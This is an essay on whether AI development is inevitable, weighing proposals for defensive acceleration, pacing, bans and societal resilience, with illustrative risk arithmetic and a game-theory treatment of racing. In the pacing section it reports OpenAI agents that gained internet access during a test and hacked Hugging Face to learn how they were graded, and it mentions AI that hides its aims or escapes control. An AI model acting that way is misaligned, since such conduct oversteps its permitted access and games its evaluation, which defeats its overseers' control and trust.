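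In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a variant called *d/acc*, short for defensive acceleration. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. He wanted faster work on cleaner indoor air, secure software and better ways of checking information. He favoured defences that people can use without giving more power to a central authority, which makes d/acc more attractive to people who share Peter Thiel's fear of a world government.

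The order in which technologies arrive affects the risk. Suppose that AI able to help amateurs make a pathogen arrives in 2028, that good defences arrive in 2031, and that each unprotected year carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The total chance is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent. It falls to 2 percent if the defences arrive two years earlier or the dangerous AI arrives two years later.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt. It doesn't require an engine, so people could have invented it before the car and had it ready when cars spread, instead of waiting decades. Similarly, a society can develop a vaccine against a disease that has not yet appeared.

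Dafoe thinks the idea is very important but doubts that people can often apply it. To apply it, they first have to find two paths that are both viable with some effort and that others are not already pursuing. Knowing even one viable next step is enough to start a profitable business, so knowing two should be rare. They then have to foresee where each path leads, including the later technologies it will make possible, and people have been bad at this.

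Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, illustrates both problems. Researchers who worried about advanced AI helped develop the method, which also made chatbots much more useful. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised the objection that these researchers may have sped up the technology they feared. Dafoe suggested that without any investment in safety, the market might have demanded an equivalent about two years later. He therefore recommended working on problems that companies will have little reason to solve in time, such as AI that hides its aims until it is powerful.

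His doubts apply less to defences that would be useful in almost any future. Cleaner air in schools would reduce influenza even if nobody released an engineered virus, so its supporters don't have to predict much. But somebody still has to pay for it, and seat belts did little good until the law made people wear them.

### Slowing down

*Pacing* means limiting how fast developers advance the most powerful AI, without banning it permanently. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports their reasoning that no company or country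 can slow the pace alone. They wanted to prepare for a slowdown rather than begin one immediately, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Using the models of that period to study the dangers of agents would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were capable enough to learn from, and he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

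Amodei was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of these agents gained internet access during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

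He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid such agreements. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, above all China, and check compliance.

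On 30 November Amodei added an outline for an American law. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that it would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and suggest that the government should be able to block training or release. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each model speeds up the research that produces a better one.

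Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei has offered to slow to 85. Häggström supposes that it might take six more generations of models to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total twelve to eighteen months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, since a company can keep using its older models for research while it waits.

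Other developers made related proposals on the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and they wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They reasoned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

Pacing AI development works only if developers can use the extra time to make AI safer, and if those who slow down are not simply overtaken by those who don't.

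### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan *regulatory capture*, in which an industry uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of many small, customised models cannot.

Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small developers. A $5 million audit adds half a percent to the cost of a billion-dollar model but multiplies the cost of a million-dollar one by six. Legislators can deal with much of the problem by applying the rules only above a certain level of spending or capability. But safety advocates worry about exempting small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

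The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits could well burden newcomers, but the waiting period mainly delays whoever has the best model and gives everyone else time to catch up, so it would be a poor way for a leading company to protect its position.

The political scientist Dave Karpf distrusts AI companies for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and argues that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. But he observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he does not want AI companies to police themselves. His argument gives legislators a reason to write the rules without deferring to Anthropic.

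In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they were worried, and proposed product liability in place of a system of approvals (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). If courts make a company pay for the harm its products cause, it has a reason to prevent that harm, and it doesn't have to wait for an official's permission. This could work well for ordinary damage, such as an agent deleting a customer's records.

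Legal liability works badly for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns. American agencies value a life saved by safety rules at roughly $13 million. At that rate, damages for about 77,000 deaths would exhaust a company worth $1 trillion, and its shareholders would lose no more if 77 million people died. An extreme catastrophe might also destroy the courts that would hear the claims.

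### Stopping

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI that surpasses humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories soon afterwards.

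A year later, four American nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). Their evidence includes cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' statements that the technology might destroy humanity. In the complaint, the groups dispute the first step of the determinist argument, objecting that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

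An injunction against five companies would bind most of the leading American developers but no Chinese ones. A lasting halt therefore needs either an agreement between governments or enough control over the necessary equipment. Controlling equipment becomes harder as better methods reduce the amount needed. If the computing needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 4,400 in three years. A lasting halt would therefore also have to limit research on methods, which would be much harder for inspectors to observe than a large data centre.

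Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Häggström, who wants developers to stop altogether, evidently thinks the evidence already justifies stopping. Much of their disagreement is about how close AI development is to catastrophe, which can't be settled by accepting or rejecting determinism.

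### Preparing the rest of society

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that this debate puts too much weight on how quickly AI's capabilities improve. They accept that AI will be transformative, but think the speed of its effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change. Someone might use AI to find a drug in a week, for example, but patients would still wait years for the trials. They want to ask how trials could become faster and better, instead of treating them as fixed or assuming that superintelligence will do away with them.

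They describe many heads of AI companies as technological determinists, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI as the main way to keep people safe. The label only partly fits the critics. They may believe that superintelligence would overwhelm society, which is a determinist view of technology's effect on society, but anyone who campaigns to slow AI must deny that its course is fixed.

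Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning the models or keeping them out of the wrong hands is not enough. Of all the responses, resilience depends least on controlling technology's course. For example, a hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is safer whoever attacks it, and whether or not any AI developer has slowed down.

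Its main weakness is that slow institutions delay beneficial uses more reliably than harmful ones. A new medicine needs approval, but a criminal can release a new computer virus without it. Attackers face other obstacles, such as the laboratory skill needed to make a pathogen, but AI may remove some of these. A well-prepared hospital would also be little help against an AI that had escaped human control and was far more capable than the hospital's defenders.

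Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time", so pacing and resilience need not compete. They disagree with Amodei more about urgency. In their tests, AI agents could not yet conduct open-ended research to a publishable standard. But the evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). These findings are compatible because AI can greatly speed up human researchers before it can replace them.

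### What a three-month delay is worth

Many people reject any attempt to slow AI because it "will happen anyway". Some invented but simple numbers show how little that settles.

Suppose that a three-month delay would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 2 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the gain is

0.02 × 8 billion = 160 million expected lives.

About 60 million people die each year, or about 15 million every three months. If AI could have saved all of them, a three-month delay would result in 15 million avoidable deaths. The true number would be much lower, because even a superb AI could not prevent every death as soon as it arrived. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, takes these deaths seriously and still wants to slow AI development.

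If AI is so nearly unstoppable that a campaign for the delay has only a 1 percent chance of success, the expected gain falls to 1.6 million lives and the expected loss to 150,000. Both are a hundredth of what they were, so the gain still exceeds the loss by the same ratio, and the delay is still worth having, as it would be at any other odds of success.

Low odds of success can make the effort a waste. Charities that distribute malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000, so the $1 billion spent on a campaign could instead save about 200,000 people. At a 1 percent chance of success, the campaign's expected net gain is 1.45 million lives, far more than the nets would save. At 0.1 percent, the expected gain is 145,000 lives, and the money would be better spent on nets.

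Other assumptions can reverse the result. The expected number of lives saved equals the 15 million lost to the delay if the delay cuts the risk by about 0.19 percentage points (15 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who thinks that three more months would cut the risk by only 0.1 points should oppose the delay, at least if AI really would save everyone who would otherwise die in those months. If the disaster would kill a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, a 2-point cut would save an expected 16 million lives, barely more than the maximum of 15 million lost to the delay.

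Extending a delay may also stop being worthwhile. Each extra year means up to 60 million more deaths, while researchers probably make the most useful improvements first. The risk reductions in this table are again invented.

| Length of delay | Cut in risk | Expected lives gained | Highest possible cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 points | 160 million | 15 million | +145 million |
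| 1 year | 3 points | 240 million | 60 million | +180 million |
| 5 years | 4 points | 320 million | 300 million | +20 million |
| 10 years | 4.2 points | 336 million | 600 million | −264 million |

On these assumptions, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.75 points. People who also count future generations will accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from living.

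Finally, if careful developers slow down, a less careful one can take the lead. If that developer's AI carries 5 points more risk than theirs, the three-month delay does more harm than good when the chance of losing the lead is above about 36 percent.

Because AI developers compete, a delay that only the careful ones observe may leave the world worse off than no delay. The claim that "it will happen anyway" leaves out this risk, because it covers only the case where an attempt at delay fails and the world ends up roughly where it would have been. A law that binds all the leading companies carries less of this risk than a promise by one of them.

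### Does inevitability excuse the people who build it?

Engineers sometimes say that if they refused to build dangerous AI, somebody else would do it. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignored people's special responsibility for what they themselves do.

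Courts also often reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. If two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, American courts have generally held both liable, even when either fire alone would have been enough.

Even someone who cares only about results should find the excuse weak, because it assumes that the builder changes nothing. Barnett and colleagues believe that people can hasten automation, and even a small change of date can matter a great deal. If a three-month delay would save 145 million expected lives, each day of delay would save about 1.6 million, so a team that brought dangerous AI forward by one day would bear heavy responsibility. Under more optimistic assumptions, the team would deserve great credit for bringing cures sooner, but it could not consistently claim that credit while denying responsibility for bringing the risks sooner.

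Amodei offers a better defence than inevitability when he argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer through a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join the company because of a responsible practice to tell the employers they turned down, and says those employers then become much more interested in the practice. This is George's case for taking the job, with the added hope of improving the rest of the laboratory.

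The defence depends on facts that are hard for outsiders to check. George expected to slow the research down, whereas Anthropic has become one of the leaders. Amodei admits that being ahead helps the company influence others but "also accelerates the field". If the acceleration does more harm than the influence does good, Anthropic has made things worse despite its good intentions. Outside evaluators can check whether the company keeps its promises, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it.

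### When belief in a race creates one

Dafoe reports that critics complain that calling AI inevitable denies citizens the chance to imagine alternatives. Belief in an unstoppable AI race might even help cause one, depending on what each developer stands to gain.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, and each values the results as follows.

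| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 12 | 4 |

Racing is better in both columns, so the company races whatever it believes about its rival. Its belief fulfils nothing.

But winning a dangerous race may be worth less than this. Suppose that racing against a rival that has slowed is worth only 7, because a rushed AI might escape everyone's control, the winner's included. Let *q* be the chance that the other company slows. Slowing is then better if

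10*q* > 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which means that *q* is above about 57 percent.

If two companies each see an 80 percent chance that the other will slow down, both will slow down, but if each puts the chance at 30 percent, both will race and feel that events have proved them right. In this situation, a confident essay arguing that nobody will hold back can help make its prediction come true.

A law can help in either case by changing the rewards. With a penalty of 5 for racing, racing in the first table is worth only 7 or −1, so slowing is better whatever the other company does. The companies then don't have to trust each other, but they do have to trust that the government will detect violations and impose the penalty, which is why Amodei so strongly emphasizes evaluators inside the companies.

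The atomic bomb shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a programme. American and British scientists feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found documents showing that the German project was nowhere near a bomb, but work at Los Alamos continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because of the German threat, left when he learned that it was not real. Almost no one else did. By then officials, factories and the war against Japan kept the programme going.

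The companies' behaviour in 2026 suggests that beliefs about rivals matter, though perhaps not as much as money. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's essay of 12 September. Some had probably wanted to slow down already and found it easier to say so alongside the others. But an endorsement commits a company to little. The companies later signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after the endorsements there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

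### What restraint has achieved so far

The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Two measures have outlasted the pause. OpenAI reported in November, in "Managing frontier AI risk", that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

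Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had forced it to. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's claim that this is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work and put off general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

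Anthropic also says that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is less informative because the company has not published how many were serious or how many it would have fixed anyway. Still, Anthropic, a leading developer, slowed down alone within months of being told that no laboratory could do so. It then chose to wait 14 days instead of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, a choice The Straits Times attributes to commercial pressure. Competition therefore limited the company's restraint but did not prevent it.

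Governments have restrained AI companies too. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with American export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and offered it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Governments can evidently act quickly to keep a leading model off the market. But limits on release do not stop a company from using its model internally to build the next one, which is what worries Amodei most.

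The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not a lack of money. Chinese companies have still built strong models, partly because they could rent chips in data centres abroad. These models trail the best American ones by some months. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for many such rentals. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to rented chips abroad.

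By holding back Chinese developers, export controls can give the leading American companies room to slow down. If Chinese developers are eight months behind, an American law could hold back every American company for up to about eight months before a Chinese one caught up. A longer delay would require China's agreement, and Chinese officials may be reluctant to accept limits from a country that is trying to keep them behind. Amodei wants to pursue export controls and an agreement with China at the same time, and counts a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents as an early step.
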